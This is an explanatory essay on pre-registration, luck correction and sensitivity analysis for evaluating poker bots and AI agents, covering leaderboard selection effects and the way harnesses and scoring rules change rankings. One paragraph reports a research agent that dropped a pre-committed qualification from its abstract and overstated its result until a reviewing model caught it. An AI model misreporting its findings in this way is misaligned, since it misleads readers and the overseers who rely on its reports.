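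In the section on later decisions, researchers state how they will respond to the results of a pilot. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20 per cent, they will give the agent 500 more tokens (pieces of text) of context. If it is above 90 per cent, they will switch to harder questions from a reserve set. These changes are legitimate because the researchers chose the rule before they had the pilot results.

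If researchers want to show that a finding holds across several models or prompts, they have to list all of them in advance and report every result. Vaccaro notes that a study that tests three models and reports all three is much stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three that "worked". Researchers also confirm that data collection has not begun and say where they will publish the raw outputs.

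Vaccaro admits that all this takes work, and that researchers will sometimes have to report an analysis they now consider second best. They can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change, and they can run unplanned analyses if they label the results as exploratory.

### Cheap reruns

Horton, Filippas and Manning, economists who use language models as experimental subjects, argue that registering a plan is useful because ordinary experiments are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes a plan more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. She compares this with meta-analysis, which combines published studies. Reanalysing them costs almost nothing, yet medical researchers widely support registering the plan.

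Another objection is that anyone can rerun the experiment if the authors publish their code. Vaccaro answers that the code shows only the version the authors kept, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to test the alternatives.

Rerunning a comparison by rescoring the same poker hands with the same tuned value function gives the same false result, whereas newly dealt hands would probably expose the error. Easy reruns can therefore replace a pre-registered plan if they produce new data and somebody actually does them.

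### Plans written after exploration

A researcher could also try many versions, find one that works and register only that one. Vaccaro addresses this in her template by asking researchers for their pilot history. Trying 15 prompts isn't wrong, but readers should know about it because the final prompt may have performed best by luck. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about this, although a public record makes lying riskier.

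In poker, a search on old hands is harmless if the analyst then deals new ones. With language models, a new "confirmatory" run may not produce new data, because the same model given the same questions with its randomness turned off will give much the same answers as before.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers get round this by registering the full procedure, along with rules for which future models are eligible, and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model did not exist at registration, nobody can have tuned the procedure to it.

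The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by humans, were AI-generated. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false finding as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the later day at least 53 per cent of the time.

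| Task | Hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the test on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of those failed on Grok 4.20.

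The food-diary figure is roughly what chance would give. If a new model's 100 answers were coin tosses, it would have about a 31 per cent chance of choosing the later day at least 53 times, so about 69 per cent of hacks would fail. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would require the model to choose the later day 59 per cent of the time, and only two results in their table reach that. Testing on the next model therefore seems to work much like dealing new hands in poker, because the researcher's earlier luck does not carry over.

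The wait is short, averaging about two weeks for the models considered. The method doesn't suit a comparison of two particular agents, since the researcher can't replace them with the next model released. But researchers could still use it to choose the judge, by registering the two agents, the questions and the judging prompt, then scoring the answers with the next eligible model.

### A sample plan for a poker match

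Suppose the makers of a poker program, A, want to show that it beats another program, B. Program A will take one seat at a six-player table and copies of B will take the other five. A plan might look like this:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | A's expected winnings in mbb/h at no-limit hold'em against five copies of B, with 100 big blinds each at the start of every hand and random seats |
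| Agents | One exact version of each program; neither learns during the match |
| Cards | An outside party draws the random seed for the shuffles after the plan is public |
| Value function | One file, with its hash in the plan; all its training hands predate the plan |
| Estimator | AIVAT, correcting for the cards and for A's random choices, with equal weight on every hand; A's action probabilities go on record before each action |
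| Test | One-tailed t-test of the corrected average against zero, at 5 per cent |
| Stopping rule | 15,500 hands, with no test before the end |
| Exclusions | An illegal action or a timeout counts as a fold; if the server fails, a new hand replaces the lost one and the report lists it |
| Report | Corrected and raw averages with standard errors, and both scores for every hand, whatever the result |

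A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single character of the file changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The makers of A can therefore commit to a value function without revealing it, then show the file to an auditor after the match. This would suit a team like Pluribus's, which kept its code private. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language-model prompts, hashes every script in its analysis, and the analysis stops if any file has changed.

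A hash alone doesn't stop an analyst from preparing 20 value functions, storing their hashes in different places and revealing only the function that gave the best result, so the plan has to be public and name a single file. An outside party draws the random seed because an analyst who knew it could work out the cards in advance and tune the values to them. If the value function will learn during the match under the past-only rule, the makers should hash the learning program and its starting values, and register the update schedule.

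The exclusion rule needs care because failures may depend on the state of the game. If A tends to run out of time in big pots that it is losing, leaving those hands out would make it look better than it is. The report should include the raw score so that readers can check the average correction.

#### How many hands to play

The number of hands depends on the smallest edge that the makers want to detect and on the test's *power*, which is the chance of detecting an edge of that size. The formula is

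n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of one hand's score and δ is the edge. For a one-tailed test at 5 per cent, z₁ is 1.645. For 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.842.

The Pluribus match gives a reasonable guess at σ. Its AIVAT estimate had a standard error of 25 mbb/h over 10,000 hands, so the standard deviation of a hand was 25 × √10,000 = 2,500. To detect an edge of 50 mbb/h, the makers need

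(2.487 × 2,500 / 50)² ≈ 15,500 hands

The raw scores had a standard error of 88, so without the correction the match would need about 192,000.

| Edge to detect (mbb/h) | Hands with AIVAT | Hands with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62,000 | 766,000 |
| 50 | 15,500 | 192,000 |
| 100 | 3,900 | 48,000 |

If A were a language model that cost $0.07 to $0.30 a hand, the range Li and colleagues give for *PokerSkill*, the 15,500 corrected hands would cost about $1,100 to $4,700, and the 192,000 raw hands about $13,000 to $58,000. A two-tailed test would need about 19,600 corrected hands instead of 15,500.

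By the same formula, the actual Pluribus match of 10,000 hands had a 64 per cent chance of detecting an edge of 50 mbb/h with AIVAT, but only a 14 per cent chance with raw scores.

The calculation also gives a margin that the makers can announce in advance, something the Claudico organisers never did. With 15,500 hands, the standard error should be about 20 mbb/h, so A needs a corrected win rate of about 33 mbb/h to be declared better. If A's rate is lower, the makers should say that the match did not show A to be better, rather than call it a tie.

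The guess at σ may be wrong, because A and B will play differently from Pluribus and its opponents. The plan can allow for this with a decision rule like those Vaccaro describes. For example, after 3,000 hands a script could report the standard deviation of the corrected scores, but not their average, and the makers would recalculate the number of hands once. This should have little effect on the error rate, because the makers can learn little from the standard deviation about who is ahead. If they want to stop as soon as the result is clear, they can register a confidence sequence and its settings instead of a fixed number of hands.

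### Adoption in machine learning

Pre-registration is still unusual in machine learning. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried it in 2020 and 2021 by having reviewers judge proposals before the authors ran the experiments.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for studies in which a model learns from one part of a dataset and predicts the rest. Even with the data and model fixed, the choice of question can decide whether the predictions look good. In an example from Hofman's earlier work, researchers predict how often people will repost a message on social media. Accuracy can be close to 100 per cent when they predict whether a message will get at least ten reposts, because so few messages do. When they predict the number of reposts instead, the same model explains only about 35 per cent of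 the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the better result.

Their template has two stages. Before training, researchers register the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. Before testing, they register the final model, disclose whether they have looked at the test data, and list any changes since the first stage. This lets them learn from the training data while keeping the test data for a single use.

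Hofman and colleagues tried the template with six doctoral students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the plan. When the researchers asked what the students would do if the test result was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, which would bias the result unless they disclosed it. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* acknowledges that making decisions before an analysis takes practice.

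By 2026, several researchers had pre-registered evaluations of language models and agents. Many of them had seen some results early or changed their plans, and they disclosed it:

- The researchers behind *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) registered their study after seeing one model's accuracy on two benchmarks.
- In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers planned to examine 200 failed episodes but found only 106 in their archive, so they examined all of them. They also dropped an agent that never failed in a pilot, as their registered stopping rule required.
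- For *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents choose measurements, the researchers registered each later change, with its date, before collecting the data it affected.
- The team behind *Gubernaut* (2026) registered a separate plan before adding a fourth model, so that readers could see they had not kept adding models until the result improved.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, shows why the original plan matters even when the researcher departs from it. Fujimura tested a system of AI agents that choose a research question, carry out the study and write a paper. The plan included a hash of every file and promised five runs, not counting a pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as one of the five and cancel the last run, and reported this as a deviation. Without a plan or a disclosure, readers would have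 seen five runs and had no reason to suspect a change.

The agents in that study also had to write plans, and one agent did not follow its plan. It was testing whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands, and had committed to qualifying its claim if scrambled data did as well as the real data. The scrambled data did as well, but the agent left the qualification out of its abstract. A second AI model, which reviewed the paper with access to the records, noticed the omission. The agent then restated its main result to say that it had not established a benefit from the satellite data. A reviewer who had seen only the paper would have found the omission much harder to catch.

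Some reporting standards now cover plans as well. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for describing AI evaluations, includes an item on whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design before building it.

### Third-party evaluators and private testing

An agent's developers can let someone else choose the evaluator instead of registering one themselves. In GTO Wizard's benchmark, the company's platform deals the hands, applies the value function and returns both the raw and the corrected score of each hand. Developers never handle the value function, so they can't tune it, and the platform uses the same one for every model.

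The third party may have its own interest in the result. GTO Wizard supplies both the opponent and the correction, and would presumably like its program to win. Outsiders have to trust that the company didn't change the value function after seeing results, but they could check this if it published a hash of the function beforehand.

A third party also can't stop developers from choosing which results to publish unless it controls publication. In the GTO Wizard benchmark, GPT-5.4's corrected result had a standard error of 3.71 bb/100 (37.1 mbb/h) after 5,000 hands. If a developer entered the same model ten times and published only the best result, it would be about 57 mbb/h too high on average, even if every run used the same unbiased evaluator.

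Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that AI companies had been able to make this kind of choice on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

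To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are within each other's margin of error, as we should expect from identical models. But a company that publishes only the higher score still gains from the noise.

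The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

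A rough calculation gives a figure of about that size if the versions differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes each, ratings have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 identical versions would be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the highest among 27 would be about 22 points too high. An extra 22 points would raise a model's expected share of wins against an equally good model from 50 to 53 per cent, and could move it up several places. If the versions really differ, the highest rating will rise further, but the extra gain reflects a better model.

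New votes reduce the part that comes from luck. Arena's leaderboard policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets any company test several private versions of a model. If the company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. The policy doesn't say that the organisers discard the earlier votes. If 1,000 private votes gave a score 22 points too high and the organisers combined them with 2,000 new ones, the score would still be about 7 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the bias.

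The policy also allows a company to withdraw a private version before its rating has settled, whereas nobody can pause the test of a public model. The company sees the private results, but the public doesn't learn how many versions it tried or how they scored. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time.

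If a log recorded the date, version, number of votes and score for every run, including withdrawn ones, readers could count the attempts behind a published result and work out how much of a lead could be due to luck. They could also see whether a developer had pre-registered ten matches separately and publicised only the one that went well.

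## Testing whether the verdict survives other reasonable choices

An analyst who registers a plan commits to one evaluator when several others might have been just as reasonable. To check whether those would have given the same verdict, the analyst can run a *sensitivity analysis*, which reports how the verdict changes across a stated set of *specifications*. Each specification is one complete set of choices, such as a particular value function, estimator, test and rule for discarding hands.

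### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that researchers usually have several reasonable options at each step of excluding, transforming and coding raw records to build a dataset. They suggest a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats the analysis on every dataset these options could produce. Using a study of how fertility affects religious and political attitudes, they show that results from a single dataset can be misleading.

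The *specification curve* came from Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson in 2020, the three psychologists behind the Beatles experiment. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes it as a kind of multiverse analysis in which researchers define the set explicitly, sort the estimates into a curve and display the choices behind each one. The full procedure has four steps:

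1. List the defensible options for each choice.
2. Run every combination. Three value functions, two estimators and two exclusion rules make 12 specifications.
3. Show all the results, usually from the lowest estimate to the highest.
4. Test the results jointly.

The joint test matters because all 12 specifications use the same data, so the same chance differences may make all 12 results significant. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks. If they are equally good, swapping their names on any task gives an equally likely set of results. The analyst can swap the names on randomly chosen tasks, rerun all 12 specifications and record the median lead. After 1,000 repetitions, the analyst counts how many of the shuffled medians are at least as large as the real one. If very few are, luck is a poor explanation for the curve as a whole.

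Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, used the same method to test six pairings of four web-browsing agents at once. The largest real gap was 14.9 percentage points. The largest gap exceeded 7.3 points in only 5 per cent of 1,000 shuffles.

### Why the set needs limits

An analysis that included every value function would be uninformative, even though each one gives an unbiased estimate if fixed in advance. As Kim and Sandholm showed with their tuned value functions, an analyst can find a value function to support any verdict, so the range of results would be the same for every player.

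A set can also be too narrow. Twenty near-copies of one value function will nearly always agree, whether or not they are right.

The analyst therefore has to limit the set and give reasons for the limits before seeing the results. For luck-corrected poker scores, three requirements would exclude most of the unsuitable choices. First, no hand may influence its own correction. Second, the estimator must be unbiased for the quantity being measured. Third, the analyst must have some reason, such as a test on other hands, to expect the value function to reduce the variance. The tuned functions fail the first requirement, averages that give less weight to uncertain hands can fail the second, and the absurd values from Ann's game fail the third.

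People can still disagree about what belongs in the set. For example, someone might exclude the Gaussian process because Kim and Sandholm trained it on only 1,000 hands at a time. Arguing about the set is better than arguing about the verdict, because both sides can give their reasons without knowing which player benefits.

### Six estimates of Pluribus's win rate

Kim and Sandholm list several estimates for Pluribus that nobody tuned to produce a particular verdict. The figures below are in mbb/h and weight every hand equally.

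| Estimator | Win rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw winnings | −70 | 88 | −242 to +102 |
| MIVAT, linear | −98 | 85 | −265 to +69 |
| MIVAT, Gaussian process | −25 | 99 | −219 to +169 |
| MIVAT, Bayesian ridge | −80 | 83 | −243 to +83 |
| MIVAT, automatic relevance determination | −80 | 83 | −243 to +83 |
| AIVAT | +48 | 25 | −1 to +97 |

Five estimates are negative and one is positive, but they don't contradict each other. Any true win rate between about −1 and +69 lies inside all six intervals. The largest disagreement, between AIVAT and linear MIVAT, is 146. If AIVAT's remaining noise is unrelated to the extra luck in the other estimate, the standard error of that difference is

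√(85² − 25²) ≈ 81

so the two are about 1.8 standard errors apart. That isn't remarkable for the largest of several gaps.

AIVAT deserves much more weight than the others because Brown and Sandholm could give it Pluribus's strategy, which lets it remove luck that the MIVAT versions leave in. With AIVAT, 10,000 hands give about as precise an estimate as 124,000 raw hands. Its small standard error alone wouldn't justify the extra weight, since one of the tuned results had an equally small one. But AIVAT's values came from self-play before the match, so they could not have been tuned to the match results.

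The five negative estimates are not independent evidence against Pluribus, because they come from the same hands and contain much of the same luck. Deciding by majority would ignore this and reverse the verdict, five to one against Pluribus. If Pluribus's true win rate were 48, the raw average would still be negative in about 29 per cent of matches, and in those matches estimates that remove little of the luck would usually be negative too. AIVAT would be negative in only about 3 per cent of matches. The two Bayesian regressions are so alike that their results match to the nearest whole number, so including both counts one method twice. An analyst could make the count 17 to one by adding a dozen more variations.

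Even averaging the estimates would be a mistake. When two unbiased estimates A and B share some of their errors, the average with the lowest variance gives B a weight proportional to

Var(A) − Cov(A, B)

Let A be the AIVAT score and B the raw score. If the luck that AIVAT removes is unrelated to the noise it leaves, the covariance of A and B equals Var(A), and the raw score gets no weight because it adds no information about Pluribus's skill beyond what the AIVAT score provides.

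This table is therefore a poor sensitivity analysis of the claim that Pluribus won. It mostly compares one precise estimator with several imprecise ones. A better test would keep Pluribus's strategy in the calculation and try several value functions that existed before the match. Running that test would require access to the program's private code.

### Anchoring in language models

In poker, the estimators at least aim at the same number. Experiments on language models often lack that advantage. Vaccaro tested whether models show *anchoring*, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates toward it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

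9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

She scored each with an anchoring index. Zero means the anchor had no effect, and on the usual definition 0.5 means estimates moved half as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, and could even report the same effect in three models from different companies, which would look like a robustness check.

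Most of Vaccaro's choices change what the experiment measures, so the spread in results doesn't mean that anchoring in models is an illusion, and she doesn't claim that it does. One model may be more prone to anchoring than another, and an anchor should have little effect on a question the model can already answer correctly. Only the outlier rule changes how the same answers are analysed. The simulation is good evidence that a selective researcher has wide latitude to choose a result, but explaining why the results vary requires breaking them down by model and question.

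### Changing the software around a model

Comparisons of AI agents have a similar problem. A language model can't edit files or run programs by itself, so developers put it inside a *harness*, or scaffold. This software gives the model tools, reports errors to it, and controls how much of its earlier work it can see and when it retries or stops.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks two of the models completed.

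| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could easily be luck. The gap between the models changes by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, which is harder to attribute to luck. That change is about three standard errors, on a rough calculation that treats all four results as independent. So the harness probably affects the two models differently, even though the data don't establish that Claude is better in any of the harnesses.

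Records of the runs suggest why. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failed action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 kept sending an incomplete edit command. PI puts no time limit on commands by default, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. When a model hits its output length limit, PI ends the run, whereas openJiuwen asks the model to continue. This kept 100 runs going, and 48 of them scored above zero. These rules about retries, time and length are design choices that leaderboards rarely show.

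Of the 30 model pairings across the three benchmarks, 13 change order in at least one harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. In its published averages, 24 of the 45 pairings change order between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven harnesses, but all 21 pairings among the seven models in the middle of the ranking changed order between harnesses.

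These counts need a benchmark of their own, because noise alone reverses close rankings. If two models are equally good and each harness gives an independent result, the chance that the order changes at least once in k harnesses is

1 − 2 × (1/2)^k

which is 88 per cent for four harnesses and 98 per cent for seven. Adding harnesses therefore produces more reversals even if the harness makes no difference. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents that carry out AI research, three models kept the same order in three harness settings, whether the score was the best of three runs or their average.

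| Study | Harness settings | Pairings that changed order | Chance of a change if two models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 3 | 0 of 3 | 75% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 4 | 13 of 30 | 88% |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 | 24 of 45 | 98% |

It is more useful to ask how much of the variation comes from particular models suiting particular harnesses. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this from 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks. If a harness helps every model equally, it changes the scores but not the order, so only the part that differs from model to model can affect a ranking. Let M be the variance due to lasting differences between models and H the variance due to the fit between model and harness. With n harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

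M / (M + H/n)

where 1 would be a perfect ranking. If M and H are equal, two harnesses give at most 0.67 and eight give 0.89, however many tasks the models attempt. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by no more than 0.10.

They also estimated how similarly two harnesses rank the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one where agents reproduce scientific results. Most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses, so the estimates are imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval for the web benchmark runs from 0.004 to 0.58. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 or above. The benchmarks are therefore far more reliable for a company buying a finished system than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better.

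Some evidence points to a smaller role for harnesses. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted average effects for eight models and four harnesses, and the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But that fit assumes that each harness adds the same amount to every model's score, so it can't detect whether two models change order between harnesses. On SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the same model's scores in different harnesses had a median range of 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and harness had a median range of 5.4 points, so the harness seems to account for much of the larger range.

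### Changing retries, costs and scoring rules

Changing only the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A always completes the same 60 per cent of tasks, while agent B has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing any task on each attempt. With one attempt each, A wins by 60 per cent to an expected 50. If each gets four attempts and needs only one success, A stays at 60 per cent and B rises to about 94, since 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94. Which score to use depends on whether the user needs the job done right the first time or can check four results and keep the best.

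Huang tested two scoring choices on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. The other choice was to subtract a penalty for cost from each agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first until the penalty reached about 5 percentage points per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it.

The mix of tasks matters too. SWE-bench draws its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 software projects, and Huang recalculated the scores with equal weight on each project. The ten leading systems form 45 pairs. Only five had a lead that was statistically significant, at least 2 points wide and little affected by the new weights. In one other pair, the new weights had a larger effect than noise could explain. The remaining 39 were too close to call. None of the leads remained significant after an adjustment for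 making 45 comparisons. Here the main threat to the ranking is the shortage of evidence for any order, rather than the choice of weights.

Analysts often vary one choice at a time to save work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a case where this would have failed. In their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness did the hard parts itself, including retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. The original scorer checked the format of the answer but not its content, so made-up records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

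Replacing only the scorer left all seven models in the comparison tied, because the harness was still doing the models' work. Replacing only the harness let the models make their own mistakes, but the original scorer graded them wrongly. After the researchers replaced both, scores across eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. A pre-registered stress test also gave the predicted result under the scorer named in the plan, but the effect disappeared when the researchers checked the same runs against the true records. Pre-registration had not prevented them from using a bad scorer, and they discovered the problem by trying a second one.

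### Dropping a handful of votes

Another kind of sensitivity analysis keeps the evaluator and changes the data. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. Because trying every subset would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the ratings. The recalculation confirms every reversal they report, but their shortcut could miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would have the same effect.

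| Source of the results | Total | Dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

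The two leaders on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. In both of the decisive votes, one of them lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on ratings because the rating formula gives them a very low probability.

Deleting those two votes measures how close the contest is. It isn't a reasonable alternative evaluator, because nobody would defend deleting exactly those two. In a direct match of 10,000 games, a lead of about 196 wins is just large enough to be statistically significant, and removing 197 of the leader's wins would reverse it. When removing two votes is enough, the models are practically tied, and the leaderboard should show that. The basketball figures suggest that close contests are common in large sets of results, not just in AI.

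The percentages are harder to compare. With a million games, a barely significant lead would be 1,960 wins, or 0.2 per cent of the total instead of 2 per cent. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged the answers to carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also has far fewer votes and only six models.

### Choosing which specifications to include

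The most serious objection to sensitivity analysis is that an analyst can choose the specifications to get the answer they want. Suppose the verdict depends on the prompt, and the analyst includes one prompt that favours agent A and one that favours agent B. A wins in half the specifications. If the analyst adds two more prompts much like the first, A wins in three quarters. The share of specifications that support a verdict is therefore not the probability that the verdict is true.

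*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) shows that even a very large set doesn't solve this. AI agents proposed ways to analyse one survey on immigration and support for welfare. The 4,392 specifications that passed a methodological review gave estimates on both sides of zero. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones. But agents with opposing personas favoured different choices, so the make-up of the set depended partly on the personas of the agents that built it.

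Vaccaro suggests that researchers pre-register the whole set, together with a rule for combining the results. This stops them from adding or removing specifications after seeing the outcome, but they could still draw up a slanted list beforehand. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* acknowledges that analysts can add or omit options selectively, and proposes asking many people to contribute options. For a contest between two agents, each developer could nominate the same number of options before the match. Neither developer could then bias the set alone, though it would still be limited to the options they thought of.

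Another objection is that weak specifications dilute strong ones. Someone who wants to cast doubt on a result could add noisy estimators until most of the set is inconclusive, and the five imprecise estimates for Pluribus have that effect. Analysts can prevent some of this by setting a minimum precision in advance, or by ranking specifications by expected standard error and reporting the most precise separately. They must not use the win rates to decide which specifications are weak. This approach works well in poker, where analysts can measure precision, but less well for scoring rules, because a precise scorer can still be wrong. ComtradeBench's scorer was, and analysts can find such errors only by checking the scorer against correct answers.

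### The cost of running every combination

A full grid can also be expensive. Li, Zhou and colleagues' comparison took 6,204 scored runs. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 63 command-line tasks cost about $290 in PI ($4.66 per task) and about $1,260 in DeepSeek Harness ($19.94 per task).

Many choices take little extra work to test, though, because the analyst can apply them to existing records. These include the value function, the weights on different tasks, the scoring rule and the treatment of unreadable answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how harnesses affect the safety of models' answers, tried three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of handling unreadable answers. Its main curve therefore has 18 specifications for each harness, without 18 separate runs of the models.

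When new runs are necessary, they can use fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running their nine benchmarks in full at more than $47,000. They estimate that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, a saving of 83 per cent, and rank models with a reliability of 0.71. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, recommends keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents completed. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings, including for new harnesses. It did not preserve the scores, so an analyst who needs to know how often an agent succeeds still has to run the full benchmark.

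The analyst can also run a random sample of the grid. A hundred specifications drawn from Vaccaro's 2,430 would be enough to estimate the share with a positive effect to within about 10 percentage points, but could easily miss a rare combination that reverses the verdict.

### Reporting a verdict that holds only in part

When specifications give different verdicts, the report should identify the choice that the verdict depends on. A reader told only that "A won in 70 per cent of specifications" can't tell whether the other 30 per cent matter.

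Changing the harness, the opponent or the number of attempts usually changes the target quantity, and when it does, each option needs its own verdict. A fair summary of the command-line results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra would be that GPT-6 Astra did clearly better in PI, the difference in OpenHands was too small to call, and the harness affected the two models differently. A company that uses only PI can act on the PI result alone. Someone who wants a verdict on the models in general has to say which harnesses count and how much, and should do so before seeing the scores.

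If the choice doesn't change the quantity being estimated, as with two unbiased value functions, estimates with opposite signs can't both be right. The analyst should then lead with the estimator they had expected to be most precise, and state whether the others differ from it by more than noise. For Pluribus, the analyst would lead with the AIVAT result and note that the five noisier estimates are compatible with it.

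Huang proposes labeling each comparison. A lead that survives the checks is "stable". Otherwise, the label gives the reason it isn't: one agent has no results on part of the target, different judges pick different winners, the gap is too small or uncertain ("underpowered"), or the winner depends on the mix of tasks. The "underpowered" label is especially useful because it distinguishes a lack of evidence from a real reversal.

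Huang also calculates the smallest change in the mix of tasks or opponents that would erase a lead. In the earlier example of agents A and B, A leads only if opponent X makes up more than a third of the games. If the games are split evenly between X and Y at first, moving 17 per cent of all games from X to Y is therefore enough to erase the lead. Readers who know which opponents they care about can then judge whether A's lead applies to them.
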